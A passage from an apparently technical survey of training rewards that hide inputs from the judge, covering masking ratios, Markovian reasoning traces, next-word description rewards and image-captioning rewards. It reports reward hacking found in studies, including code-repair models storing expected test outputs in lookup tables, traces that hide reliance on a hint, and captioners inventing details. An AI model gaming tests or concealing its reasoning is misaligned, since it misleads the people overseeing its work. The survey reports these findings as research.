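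The decoder also worked best at an intermediate strength. Increasing its depth from 8 layers to 32 raised classification accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%, but widening the deeper decoder gave worse results. Yang and colleagues suggest that a weak decoder leaves the encoder to handle pixel details, while an overly strong one does work the encoder should have learned to do. A reconstructor that scores a policy's text could cause the same two problems.

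*V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained on more than a million hours of video and kept the block masks of its smaller predecessor. But *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) tried two features of a later version, V-JEPA 2.1, in image pretraining: its masks and its extra reward for predicting patches the network could already see. It found that both lowered performance on every measure.

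Specialised datasets show the same dependence on the task:

- For brain scans, *ICHOR* (2026) got its best overall results in identifying patients with signs of Alzheimer's disease by hiding 50%, rather than 25% or 75%, although reconstructions looked sharper at higher ratios.
- For telescope images, *Masked Autoencoder Pretraining on Strong-Lensing Images for Joint Dark-Matter Model Classification* (2025) found 50% better for sharpening images and 90% better for classifying them.
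- For driving videos, *Mask What Matters* (2026) found that hiding 80% was worse than 60% on every measure, while going below 60% improved the labelling of image regions but harmed depth estimates and the tracking of objects.

The trade-off therefore persists in models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and the design of the largest image and video models still reflects it. The evidence for text comes from smaller models. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), a 210-million-parameter model's score on one question-answering test fell from 64.4 to 58.5 when the share of hidden tokens rose from 20% to 50%. Today's largest language models mostly predict the next word, so they have no masking ratio to tune.

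*Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (2025) also concludes that the best masking ratio depends on the task and model size. It proposes drawing a new ratio at random during training, so that the network trains both on inputs with a little missing and on inputs with a lot missing.

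## Scoring reasoning without showing the question

In masked pretraining, hiding more of the input helped until it removed information the network needed. A developer could study this trade-off in reasoning by training two policies that differ only in whether the judge can read the question. Viteri and colleagues came closest to running that experiment.

### A trace that has to replace the question

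In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, 10 times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference between their weights. In what Viteri and colleagues call Markovian training, the policy reads the question and writes a trace of at most 100 tokens. The same network then has to predict the answer from the trace alone, without seeing the question.

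Late in training, the policy's trace restated the largest frog's weight and the ratio, divided 120 by 10 to get 12, and subtracted to get 108. The frozen copy from before training stopped at the equation 10x = 120. A reader could solve that for the smallest frog's weight, but wouldn't know that the problem asks for a difference.

The reward introduced earlier compares these two traces:

R = ln π(answer | trace) − ln π′(answer | trace′)

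Suppose the trained model gives 108 a probability of 0.8 after its own trace, and the frozen copy gives it 0.1 after the other trace. The reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.08.

The policy generates several traces for each question, while the frozen copy generates only one. The frozen copy's term is therefore the same for all of a question's traces, and it cancels out when training turns the rewards into advantages. The term is a useful measure of progress, but which traces training reinforces depends only on how probable each trace makes the correct answer.

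The loss for each trace has three parts:

loss = −A · ln u(trace | question) − A + 0.1 · KL(u ‖ u′)

Here A is the trace's advantage, u is the trained model's probability of writing a given trace, and u′ is the frozen copy's. The first part makes good traces more likely. The second makes the network better at predicting the answer from a trace. The third, called a KL penalty, discourages private codes by penalizing drift from the frozen copy's wording, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning is correct.

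### What hiding the question costs

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model with the same settings but included the question in its input when it predicted the answer. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, SVAMP contains simple word problems, and MMLU contains four-option exam questions on many subjects.

| Test | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
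|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The differences between the two trained models are within the margins of error on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and the sums, but the losses on GSM8K and MMLU are larger. MMLU alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference in the means, which would be only 1.2 points without it.

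One explanation for the MMLU loss is that the model needed the question. The 150-token cap for MMLU may not leave room to restate a long question and four options and also reason about them. Another explanation is that the model with the question often knew the answer already, so its higher score is weak evidence about its traces.

The training method may also be responsible. With the question still hidden, removing the second part of the loss lowered the MMLU score from 55.5% to 46.6%. A variant labelled only "Unnorm", apparently also trained with the question hidden, reached 62.8%. Neither change gave the model more information when it answered, but the two scores differed by 16 points, a larger difference than showing it the question made. On Wikipedia articles, the model that could still read the passage predicted its continuation worse than the model that could not, with average log-probabilities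 of −2.90 and −2.56. More information should not make prediction harder, so the two models probably differed in how well training had worked.

Viteri and colleagues changed access to the question in training and testing together. They did not report how the question-hidden model performs on MMLU when it gets the question back, which would show how much of the loss comes from missing information during testing. They also did not give the question-visible model's traces to a reader that couldn't see the question, which would show whether hiding the question in training makes traces more complete. Training with several length caps would test whether 150 tokens is too few.

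The results also depend on the model. With the question hidden, the GSM8K score of a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, rose from 13.0% to 71.6%, but its score on the sums rose only from 0.0% to 0.5%. There was no run of this model with the question visible for comparison.

### Damaging the trace

If a model uses its trace, damaging the trace should make its answers worse. Viteri and colleagues deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, and cut text from either end, damaging between 20% and 100% of each trace. They then compared how much each model's performance dropped.

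On Wikipedia text, the question-hidden model's log-probability fell by 0.24 more than the other model's at 20% damage and by 0.98 more at 100%. On the question-answering tests, its accuracy fell by an average of 25.0 points more than the other model's on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU.

The exception was the sums, where the question-hidden model lost 1.5 points less than the model that could see the numbers. Both models lost about half of their correct answers when 20% of the characters were replaced. Viteri and colleagues suggest that a garbled trace may be harder to handle when it conflicts with correct numbers in the question. A simpler reason the two models were so close is that seeing the numbers doesn't let a model bypass the trace if it can't add them without working through the steps.

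On the other tests, some of the question-hidden model's extra fragility is expected, because when the whole trace is garbled, it has no other information about the problem, while the question-visible model can still read the question. The result shows that the question-hidden model depends on its trace, but not that its traces contain better reasoning. The small difference on MMLU is more informative. The question-visible model also did much worse there when its traces were damaged, so it probably wasn't ignoring them, although the garbled text may simply have confused it.

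As training on GSM8K went on, Llama's traces also became more helpful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Viteri and colleagues take this as evidence that the traces contain ordinary language, since GPT-2 should be unable to decode anything sophisticated. That is a reasonable argument against private codes, but it doesn't rule out leakage. The frog trace ends by stating the answer, and a trace for one of the sums includes the words "The answer is 761". GPT-2 could copy either number without following the reasoning.

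### Describing the next word without naming it

Stating the answer does little harm when only one answer is correct. But in ordinary text, several next words may be reasonable, and a policy that names its top choice hides the others. Shen and colleagues designed *BOW* to prevent this. One of their contexts describes Mary, who works in a hospital and deals with patients and medical staff, and ends with "Mary is a". The next word is "nurse", which the original model already preferred, but "doctor" would also fit.

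They began with about 45,000 contexts from long stories, using a language model to select places where the next word takes some reasoning to predict. The policy reads a context and writes five traces. It is instructed to describe the possible next words neutrally, cover all the plausible ones, and include whatever a reader without the context would need. The core reward, as in the marathon example, is the probability the frozen judge assigns to the actual next word.

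During training, the policy sometimes listed only a few candidates or wrote longer prose around its preferred word. The core reward encourages this because an overconfident trace can score higher on average than a calibrated one. Suppose "nurse" is right 40% of the time in contexts like Mary's, and "doctor" and "technician" are right 30% of the time each. A balanced trace that leads the judge to those probabilities scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 on average. A trace that favours "nurse" might lead the judge to give that word a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, for an average score of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38.

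Shen and colleagues therefore added a breadth term:

R = P(w | trace) − 0.1 · Σ_v |P(v | trace) − P(v | context)|

Here w is the actual next word, and the sum runs over the words v to which the judge assigns high probability. The judge now also reads the context, in a separate pass used only as a reference. This doesn't reopen the bypass, because the reference is the same for every trace and the score gives no credit for how well it predicts w.

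If the judge's reference for Mary's job matches the true frequencies, the balanced trace gets no penalty, and its average reward stays at 0.34. The trace that favours "nurse" differs from the reference by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so its average reward falls from 0.38 to 0.30. But if the judge is biased towards "nurse", the policy learns that bias through the breadth term.

The logarithmic reward in Shen and colleagues' theoretical analysis would give the balanced trace a higher score than the other trace (−1.57 bits versus −2.12) without using the context.

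They tested the trained models on two benchmarks about ambiguity. SharedRef tests how a model handles a phrase that could refer to more than one thing. HoWN-Simple prompts the model for a simple definition of a word with several meanings and measures how often the response gives only one. The table also includes two of their comparison methods, in which the policy predicts the next word with the context visible.

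| Training | SharedRef correct, Qwen | Only one meaning, Qwen | SharedRef correct, Llama | Only one meaning, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 48.2% | 14.1% | 28.2% |
| Exact-match reward | 56.4% | 48.5% | 13.7% | 25.0% |
| Information-gain reward | 15.4% | 61.1% | 15.9% | 28.2% |
| *BOW*, core reward | 50.7% | 44.4% | 21.2% | 8.6% |
| *BOW* with breadth term | 78.9% | 31.9% | 29.1% | 7.4% |

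The full method did best on both benchmarks with both models, but it is less clear how much hiding the context contributed. With Qwen, the core reward did worse on SharedRef than the exact-match reward, and adding the breadth term, which uses the context, produced most of the final improvement. With Llama, the core reward alone produced nearly all of the reduction in one-meaning definitions.

General ability changed little. Across ten reasoning benchmarks, Qwen's average was 69.7 before training, 69.7 with the core reward and 70.8 with the breadth term. Llama's corresponding averages were 67.1, 68.2 and 67.4. The core reward also worked with different judges. Replacing the usual 8-billion-parameter judge with a 1-billion-parameter one changed Qwen's average by only 0.27 points.

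People then compared traces from four versions of Qwen on 150 contexts. They chose the trace that best covered the possible next words and the one whose description best matched the word they expected. They could choose more than one trace, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Version of Qwen | Best coverage | Best match to expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 69% |
| Exact-match reward | 25% | 67% |
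| *BOW*, core reward | 52% | 81% |
| *BOW* with breadth term | 83% | 41% |

The ranking of the two versions of *BOW* reversed. For the context "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the", the core version listed several objects and called "window" the most likely. The breadth version ended with a description broad enough to include anything related to weather, outdoor activities or the speaker's surroundings. That description leaves the alternatives open, but a reader would learn more about what comes next from the core version.

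None of these comparisons changes only the judge's access to the context. The exact-match policy has different instructions, must choose one word, and receives a reward of either 1 or 0. The information-gain version uses a different judge and a logarithmic reward. Shen and colleagues consider a judge that reads both the context and the trace, but only in theory, and they did not train a policy with one. The experiment by Viteri and colleagues is better controlled during training, although it also changes what the model sees during the test.

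### Keeping the question in view

If a model will always have the question when it answers, its reasoning trace doesn't need to repeat the information in the question. Several training methods therefore keep the question, or the preceding text, visible and reward traces that help the model predict correctly.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, had a 14-billion-parameter model reason about the next token in mathematical texts and then predict it. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise, and the reasoning trace is not scored. They chose this rule because earlier rewards for helpful reasoning had encouraged models to repeat the target token in the trace. Hiding the context would not have solved this leakage problem, and the similar collapse in *BOW* happened with the context hidden.

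On the hardest tokens, the starting model was 20.4% accurate when predicting without reasoning, and the trained model was 23.8% accurate with reasoning. The starting model was only 1.4% accurate when asked to reason, so some of what it learned in training was how to do the task. Accuracy also improved on ordinary questions, rising from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

*RLP* uses an information-gain reward instead:

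r = log p(next token | context, trace) − log p̄(next token | context)

The baseline p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without seeing a trace. A trace that raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 earns a reward of log 2, so a trace can receive credit without making the right token the most likely one. *RLP* argues that a frozen baseline would drift too far from the model, while one with no lag would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

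As in Markovian training, though, all traces for a given context share the same baseline, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward before updating the model, so the baseline cancels out however quickly it changes. In both methods, a trace does well if it makes the target more probable than the other traces do. The rewards differ mainly in whether the model can see the context when it predicts the target.

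With the context visible, *RLP* still raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0. Ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After both models had the same further training, the gap narrowed to 42.5 versus 39.9. Another experiment gave ordinary pretraining 35 times as much text so that both methods used the same amount of computation, and *RLP* still led by 5.3 points. It also beat the exact-match method by 1.7 points with the same amount of input text and by 7.2 with the same amount of computation.

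These gains show how far real models are from the ideal judge. The models had the questions during the tests, so the gains don't show that the traces make sense on their own. *RLP* also found that a KL penalty lowered the average from 42.2 to about 41.4, which is a reason to omit it if accuracy is the only goal. But Viteri and colleagues use the penalty to keep traces readable, and these tests didn't measure readability.

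### Paying for each word

*Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) objects to applying the standard information bottleneck to traces. The bottleneck assumes that everything the answer depends on passes through the trace, but a language model normally reads the question and the trace together. Under the standard objective, a trace can earn credit for repeating information the model already has.

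Their conditional information bottleneck rewards only what the trace adds to the question:

maximise I(trace; answer | question) − β · I(question; trace)

For an ideal reader, the first term is zero when the trace is written from the question alone, so the objective makes sense only for a model with limited computation. Massoli and colleagues replace both terms with quantities they can calculate:

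reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus β · Σ log Q(word | earlier words in the trace)

The penalty for each token is β times how surprising the token is under Q, a frozen language model. With β at 0.00005, a 5,000-token trace with an average surprise of 0.5 would lose 0.125 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point. A plain length penalty is the special case in which every token gets the same penalty.

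Q never sees the question, so this method also hides an input from part of the scoring, but the effect is the opposite of the one in *BOW*. Restating that a baker made 36 muffins is penalized because Q can't predict the muffins without the question, and it doesn't help the policy, which can already see the problem. Under a judge that sees only the trace, the same sentence can be worth including. Traces trained with the conditional bottleneck should therefore be harder to follow without the question, although Massoli and colleagues did not test this.

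The model that sees the question stayed about as accurate with shorter traces. One 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8% on five mathematics benchmarks with traces of 6,747 tokens before training, and 46.3% with 5,101 tokens after. Using a larger model to score the reasoning cut the average to 3,370 tokens, with accuracy at 44.7%, almost the same as before training.

To check whether varying the penalty by token mattered, Massoli and colleagues also trained models with an equal penalty for every token. At nearly the same trace length, the models with variable penalties were 1.6 to 3.9 points more accurate. They also used about half as many redundant phrases as the most accurate equal-penalty models.

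### Why a sufficient trace may not be a faithful one

A trace can contain everything a reader needs and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Suppose the muffin problem comes with a note saying that a professor guessed 54. The policy could take the answer from the note and then write that 36 / 2 = 18 and 36 + 18 = 54. A trace-only judge would give this full marks, because the steps are correct, lead to the right answer, and don't show that the policy relied on the note.

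*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) breaks faithfulness into three requirements. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the prompt adds no information about the answer once the trace is known, and necessary if changing the trace would change the answer. A trace can meet any one of these without meeting the others.

Markovian training forces the final prediction to depend on the trace, since the trace is the network's only input at that point. Hiding the question doesn't control how the policy produced the trace, so the policy could still compute the answer first and write the steps afterward, though Viteri and colleagues consider this unlikely because of the KL penalty and the length cap.

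Tests that damage or remove the trace also have limits here. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B included an acknowledgment of the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less, so sensitivity to a missing trace was a poor guide to which model disclosed the hint's influence more often.

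Jia and colleagues also tried a compromise between hiding the question and showing it. The policy reads the question throughout, and the reward still depends only on the answer, but the weight update is restricted. One version, the update mask, prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt when the update is calculated. Another, CoT Gradient, lets only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to the update.

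They tested these methods on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught a small model to follow the guess, usually without mentioning it. Both restrictions made the model mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In a code-repair task, models trained with each of the methods cheated by storing the expected test outputs in a lookup table. Their programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The traces almost never mentioned the table after ordinary training, but were much more likely to mention it after training with the update mask or CoT Gradient.

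The improvement also held for hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only in the test. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on problems without hints, and the two models followed wrong hints about equally often. When the CoT Gradient model followed a wrong hint, the hint appeared in its trace about 90% of the time, whereas under ordinary training such mentions became rarer as training continued.

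## Scoring image descriptions without showing the image

A policy can reveal a question hidden from the judge by copying it into its trace. It can't copy a photograph into a caption, so a judge that reads only the caption has to rely on what the policy chose to describe. Nobody can list everything a good description should contain, either. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a caption by how well it lets a reader answer questions about the image.

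### Questions as a test of a caption

The policy sees an image and writes a caption. A text-only language model then reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image. If the caption mentions a red frisbee, for example, the judge can say what colour the frisbee is. The reward for a caption c is the judge's accuracy:

R(c) = (1/N) · Σ_k 1[ judge(c, q_k) = a_k ]

q_k is the k-th of N questions drawn at random from those written for the image, a_k is its correct answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the judge is right and 0 otherwise. The options appear in a new random order each time, because language models tend to favour certain positions. The policy is never given the questions, so it has to describe anything someone might ask about.

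A large vision-language model wrote five questions for each image. Xing and colleagues then used a smaller one, M, as a filter:

keep (q, a) if M(q, image) = a and M(q) ≠ a

The second condition removes questions that a model can answer without the image, such as one about the colour of a stop sign. As a partial-input test, M answered every question four times with the image and four times without it, and the researchers kept those on which its accuracy was high with the image and low without it. A judge that saw the image could answer most of the remaining questions without using the caption.

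To test the filter, Xing and colleagues trained one policy on 20,000 examples that had passed it and another on 20,000 that had failed because of leakage. The second policy scored 1.1 points lower on average. They attribute the small difference to the filter's strictness, since it also rejected questions with little or no leakage.

### Judges that rate what they can see

Xing and colleagues also trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with two judges that were given the image and rated the caption's quality. They then had a text-only model answer questions from eleven benchmarks using each policy's captions.

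| Reward used to train the captioner | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.9 |
| Rating from a reward model that sees the image | 38.4 |
| Rating from a vision-language model that sees the image | 42.5 |
| Text-only judge's accuracy (*CapRL*) | 48.3 |

An untrained model with 72 billion parameters also scored 48.3. The two rating judges failed in opposite ways. The reward model was trained on short captions, and the policy trained with it wrote shorter and shorter captions until they contained only ":description". The other judge gave higher scores to long captions, so its policy added irrelevant text, including repeated claims that the caption was high quality.

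The judges in this comparison differ in more than access to the image. *CapRL*'s judge answers specific questions, and a program checks its answers against a key, while the other judges give an overall impression. The test also closely resembles *CapRL*'s reward and uses a fine-tuned version of the same judge. In a less similar test, Xing and colleagues trained new vision-language models on two existing datasets, using either the original captions or *CapRL*'s captions for the same images. *CapRL*'s captions raised the average score over twelve benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 with one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 with the other.

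The method needs few questions. With one question per image, the average on five benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 48.0, and with two or three it reached 48.5. Because the policy writes the description without access to the question, even one question rewards thoroughness. Scoring each description on four draws instead of one added 1.1 points, and eight draws did no better than four.

### Why the reward favours guessing

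A text-only judge can't distinguish an observed detail from an invented one. Suppose the policy can't identify the frisbee's colour, and a question offers four colours. If the caption leaves the colour out, the judge has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. If the policy assigns a 40% probability to red and calls the frisbee red, the judge will be right 40% of the time. The reward goes up even though most such statements are false. Writing "possibly red" might earn just as much, but the policy has no incentive to add "possibly". Invented details that no question covers don't lower the reward.

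Results from a follow-up fit this argument. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an image the captions covered and how much of what they stated was correct. Training raised coverage from 59.3 to 73.7 but factuality only from 79.3 to 80.5. The untrained 72-billion-parameter model had lower coverage (69.7) and higher factuality (83.8) than the trained model.

*CapRL++* also extends the method to video, with questions about when events happen as well as what is visible. Its reward has three parts:

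R = accuracy + α · format + β · length

The format term checks that timestamps are valid and in order. The length term gives full credit up to 2,048 tokens and none above 3,072. Without the length term, captions kept growing because every extra detail might answer a question, and more than 30% reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues trained on images before video, which gave an average of 26.1 on three video benchmarks, compared with 25.0 for training on video alone.

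On a broader set of video tests, where a text-only model answers from the captions, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 41.2 to 47.5. A policy trained on a vision-language model's ratings reached 44.7. But none of the three reward terms checks whether a statement is true of the video, and the captions became less precise when compared with reference descriptions:

| Benchmark | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
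|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of precision partly to invented details and partly to correct details that the references leave out, but these scores don't distinguish between the two.

The questions also limit what the reward can measure. A model writes them, and a smaller model must be able to answer them from the image. Details that either model tends to miss, such as small print or an object in a dark corner, will rarely affect the reward, even when they matter to a person using the caption.

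### Answering again from a description

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use a similar reward for models that answer questions themselves. They worry that such models take language shortcuts, answering from the wording of a question without using the image. Their policy reads the image and the question, then writes a description, some reasoning and an answer. The same model then has to answer again from only the question and the description. The description earns a reward if this second answer is correct:

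r = 1[ model(question, description) = correct answer ]

The original answer has its own reward, and training calculates separate advantages for the two attempts before combining their losses. The method needs no second model. In one example, it increased the time for 20 training steps from about 10.5 hours to 13.

Li and colleagues compared it with a method that rewards only the final answer, training both on the same 47,000 examples. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

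| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward only | With description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

To test whether the models took fewer shortcuts, Li and colleagues gave each description and question to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The language shortcut rate is the share of all test items that the policy answered correctly but Gemini could not answer correctly from the description. Removing the description reward raised the average rate across the seven benchmarks from 8.4% to 9.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and left it at 8.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's printed averages are higher and show a gap for both models, but they don't match the individual results. On one benchmark of real-world photographs, the larger model's rate was 13.4% with the description reward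 and 10.8% without it.

The shortcut rate can be too high because the policy still has access to the image while it reasons, so a correct answer after an incomplete description may come from the image rather than a language shortcut. The rate can also be too low, because a description that simply leaks the answer counts as sufficient.

Leakage is a serious risk here because the policy knows the question when it writes the description. If the question is how many birds are in a photo, the policy can write "there are four birds" and describe nothing else. If it guessed four from the wording of the question, the second attempt will repeat the guess. Whenever the guess is right, the policy will earn both rewards, including the one meant to prevent this language shortcut.

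Yu and colleagues dealt with leakage in reasoning by deleting the answer from the trace. Deleting the answer would work badly for descriptions, because an honest description should also contain it, as in "four birds". *CapRL* avoids the problem by hiding the questions from the captioner, but its captions must then include many details that nobody asks about.

### Self-reward against a teacher with the image

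To compare rewards for descriptions, researchers need to know which descriptions are correct. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used two puzzles whose descriptions a program can check. One is Sudoku, where a correct description lists the digits in the grid. The other shows points joined by lines and asks the model to colour the points with as few colours as possible so that joined points have different colours. A correct description of this puzzle lists which points are joined.

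They found that rewarding only the final answer improved reasoning more than description. A model can describe a puzzle perfectly and still earn nothing because it fails to solve it. They then measured how closely several rewards tracked the correctness of the description, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none:

| Reward | Colouring, Qwen | Colouring, InternVL | Sudoku, Qwen | Sudoku, InternVL |
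|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Image–text similarity score | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Self-reward, one attempt | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Self-reward, average of four attempts | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Teacher that sees the image | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The self-reward comes from *Vision-SR1*. The teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, writes its own description of the puzzle, and a program compares the policy's description with it. With one attempt, the self-reward was hardly better than the final answer, probably because both depend on whether the model solves the puzzle. Even after training, the Qwen model solved only about 31% of the colouring puzzles when given a correct description, so a perfect description would usually earn no self-reward. Averaging four attempts removes much of this noise, and on Sudoku the averaged self-reward came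 close to the teacher's reward.

Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on the colouring puzzles. All the runs used the final-answer reward, and three of them also used a description reward with equal weight.

| Description reward | Puzzles solved | Descriptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 22.6% |
| Self-reward, one attempt | 18.4% | 21.8% |
| Teacher that sees the image | 21.0% | 25.0% |
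| Exact check by a program | 22.4% | 25.4% |

The teacher did better than the self-reward, but each method was run only once, on 500 test puzzles, and the teacher's lead over using no description reward was 11 puzzles. Wu and colleagues did not train with the four-attempt version, which the correlations suggest would have been a much stronger alternative to the teacher.

They also tried a teacher on ordinary visual questions, using data from *Vision-SR1*. This teacher saw the image, the question and the description, and judged whether the description was accurate and sufficient. Compared with rewarding only the answer, using the teacher raised scores from 27.4 to 28.7 on a mathematics benchmark and from 24.2 to 25.1 on college-level questions, and made no difference on a test of hallucination. They did not train a self-reward model for these tasks, so they showed the teacher's advantage over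 self-reward only on the colouring puzzles.

### Using the image to check claims

A judge that sees the image can answer questions about it without using the caption, but it has to read the caption to check its claims. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on this kind of checking. The judge receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption written by another model. It looks for facts that the policy omitted or contradicted, then checks each disagreement against the image. The policy loses no reward for disagreeing with the reference when the reference is wrong. The judge gives separate scores for correctness, completeness and writing quality.

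Lu and colleagues analyse an idealised version. An image contains N facts, and the reference mentions m of them at random. The policy states c facts correctly and makes e errors. The probability that it covers everything in the reference is

Π_{i=0}^{m−1} (c − i) / (N − i)

and the probability that none of its errors concerns a fact in the reference is

Π_{j=0}^{e−1} (N − m − j) / (N − j)

If N is 10, m is 2, c is 8 and e is 2, both probabilities are 0.62. Correcting one error raises both to 0.8. With a longer reference that mentions four facts, the same correction raises them from 0.33 to 0.6. A longer reference therefore gives a stronger incentive to correct errors, but the best caption for either reference has all ten facts and no errors, so a policy can in principle become better than the reference it learns from.

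The analysis assumes that references mention facts at random, while real captions tend to mention the obvious ones. It also shows that the judge can miss invented details. If the policy invents a bird in a part of the sky that the reference doesn't describe, the captions don't contradict each other, and the judge may never check for the bird.

Two rounds of this method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's factuality score from 76.25 to 86.42 and its coverage score from 71.30 to 74.18. The second round started again from the original model and used references written by the first-round policy. On the same tests, *CapRL* scored 63.76 for factuality and 69.53 for coverage, though the two captioners started from different models, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. When a text-only model answered questions from their captions, *VCap* and *CapRL* scored almost the same, 66.58 and 66.56, despite differing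 by almost 23 points in factuality. This would be expected if such questions seldom expose invented details.

Lu and colleagues also retrained the first-round policy with one of the judge's inputs removed.

| What the judge sees besides the policy's caption | Factuality | Average of three caption measures |
|---|---|---|
| Policy not trained | 76.25 | 77.91 |
| Image and reference | 81.48 | 81.52 |
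| Reference only | 81.37 | 81.04 |
| Image only | 76.27 | 77.65 |

Hiding the image from the judge barely changed factuality, while hiding the reference removed the entire gain. On a second benchmark, hiding the image lowered the score by 1.66 points and hiding the reference lowered it by 3.80. The reference evidently contained most of the information the judge needed, and the judge made poor use of the image when the reference was hidden. The image might matter more when references are less reliable, but this experiment did not vary their reliability.

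For 500 images, a judge model listed facts that captions from *VCap* and four larger models had missed or got wrong, and human annotators checked whether each listed error was real. Based on the annotators' verdicts, *VCap* ranked first on average. Its captions were about 1,500 words long, at least three times as long as the others, which makes omissions less likely. The reward agreed with this ranking for 61.1% of pairs. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for random choice, but they count ties as agreement, so the true baseline is probably higher.

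*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) also uses a reference to find disagreements and the image to settle them, but counts each error instead of asking for overall scores. If the judge finds D differences between the captions, the two versions of the reward are

relative reward = 1/2 − (E_policy − E_reference) / (2 · W · D)

policy-only reward = 1 − E_policy / (W · D)

Each E is the number of errors in a caption, weighted by severity, and W is the largest weight. Suppose there are five differences, all errors have the same weight, and the policy's caption gets one difference wrong while the reference caption gets three wrong. The relative reward is then 0.7 and the policy-only reward is 0.8. The relative reward encourages fuller captions because the policy scores higher when it includes a detail that the reference missed.

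The experiments compared these rewards with overall ratings from the same judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which saw the image in every case. All policies in the table started from the same fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model and trained on the same images.

| Reward | Average F1 on a captioning benchmark |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 69.5 |
| Overall rating, image only | 65.8 |
| Overall rating, image and reference | 67.9 |
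| Claim differences, policy-only | 69.3 |
| Claim differences, relative | 71.5 |

The overall ratings quickly reduced hallucination, but mainly by making captions shorter and less complete. The last three rows use the same judge, which sees both the image and a reference, so their different results show that the form of the judgment matters. This comparison is better controlled than the one in *CapRL*, but it includes no text-only judge.

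Counting errors separately also lets a developer balance hallucinations against missing facts. With equal weights, the relative reward produced captions with an average of 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. Penalising severe errors twice as much as minor ones reduced hallucinations to 1.32 but raised missing facts to 0.92.

As with *VCap*, the reference made the judge more thorough. Gemini saw the image both times it examined the same captions, but it reported 1.52 hallucinations per caption with a human-written reference and 0.97 without one. Human experts reviewed about 300 of its judgments and agreed with 87%. But Gemini supplied both the training rewards and the error counts, so a policy that learned to make errors Gemini overlooks would appear more accurate than it is.

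Text-only questions reward coverage but don't catch guesses. Checking claims against the image does catch false statements, though it depends on a reference to find them. A developer could combine both methods by having a text-only judge score what the caption conveys and a second judge, which sees the image, penalise claims that the image contradicts.

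## Rebuilding a model's internal state from text alone

A caption's score under *CapRL* depends on which questions someone wrote about the image. Scoring a reconstruction requires no questions, because a program can measure how close it is to the hidden input. This method can therefore score descriptions of things that nobody knows how to describe, such as a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates for each token as it reads. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude models.

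### Training a writer and a reader

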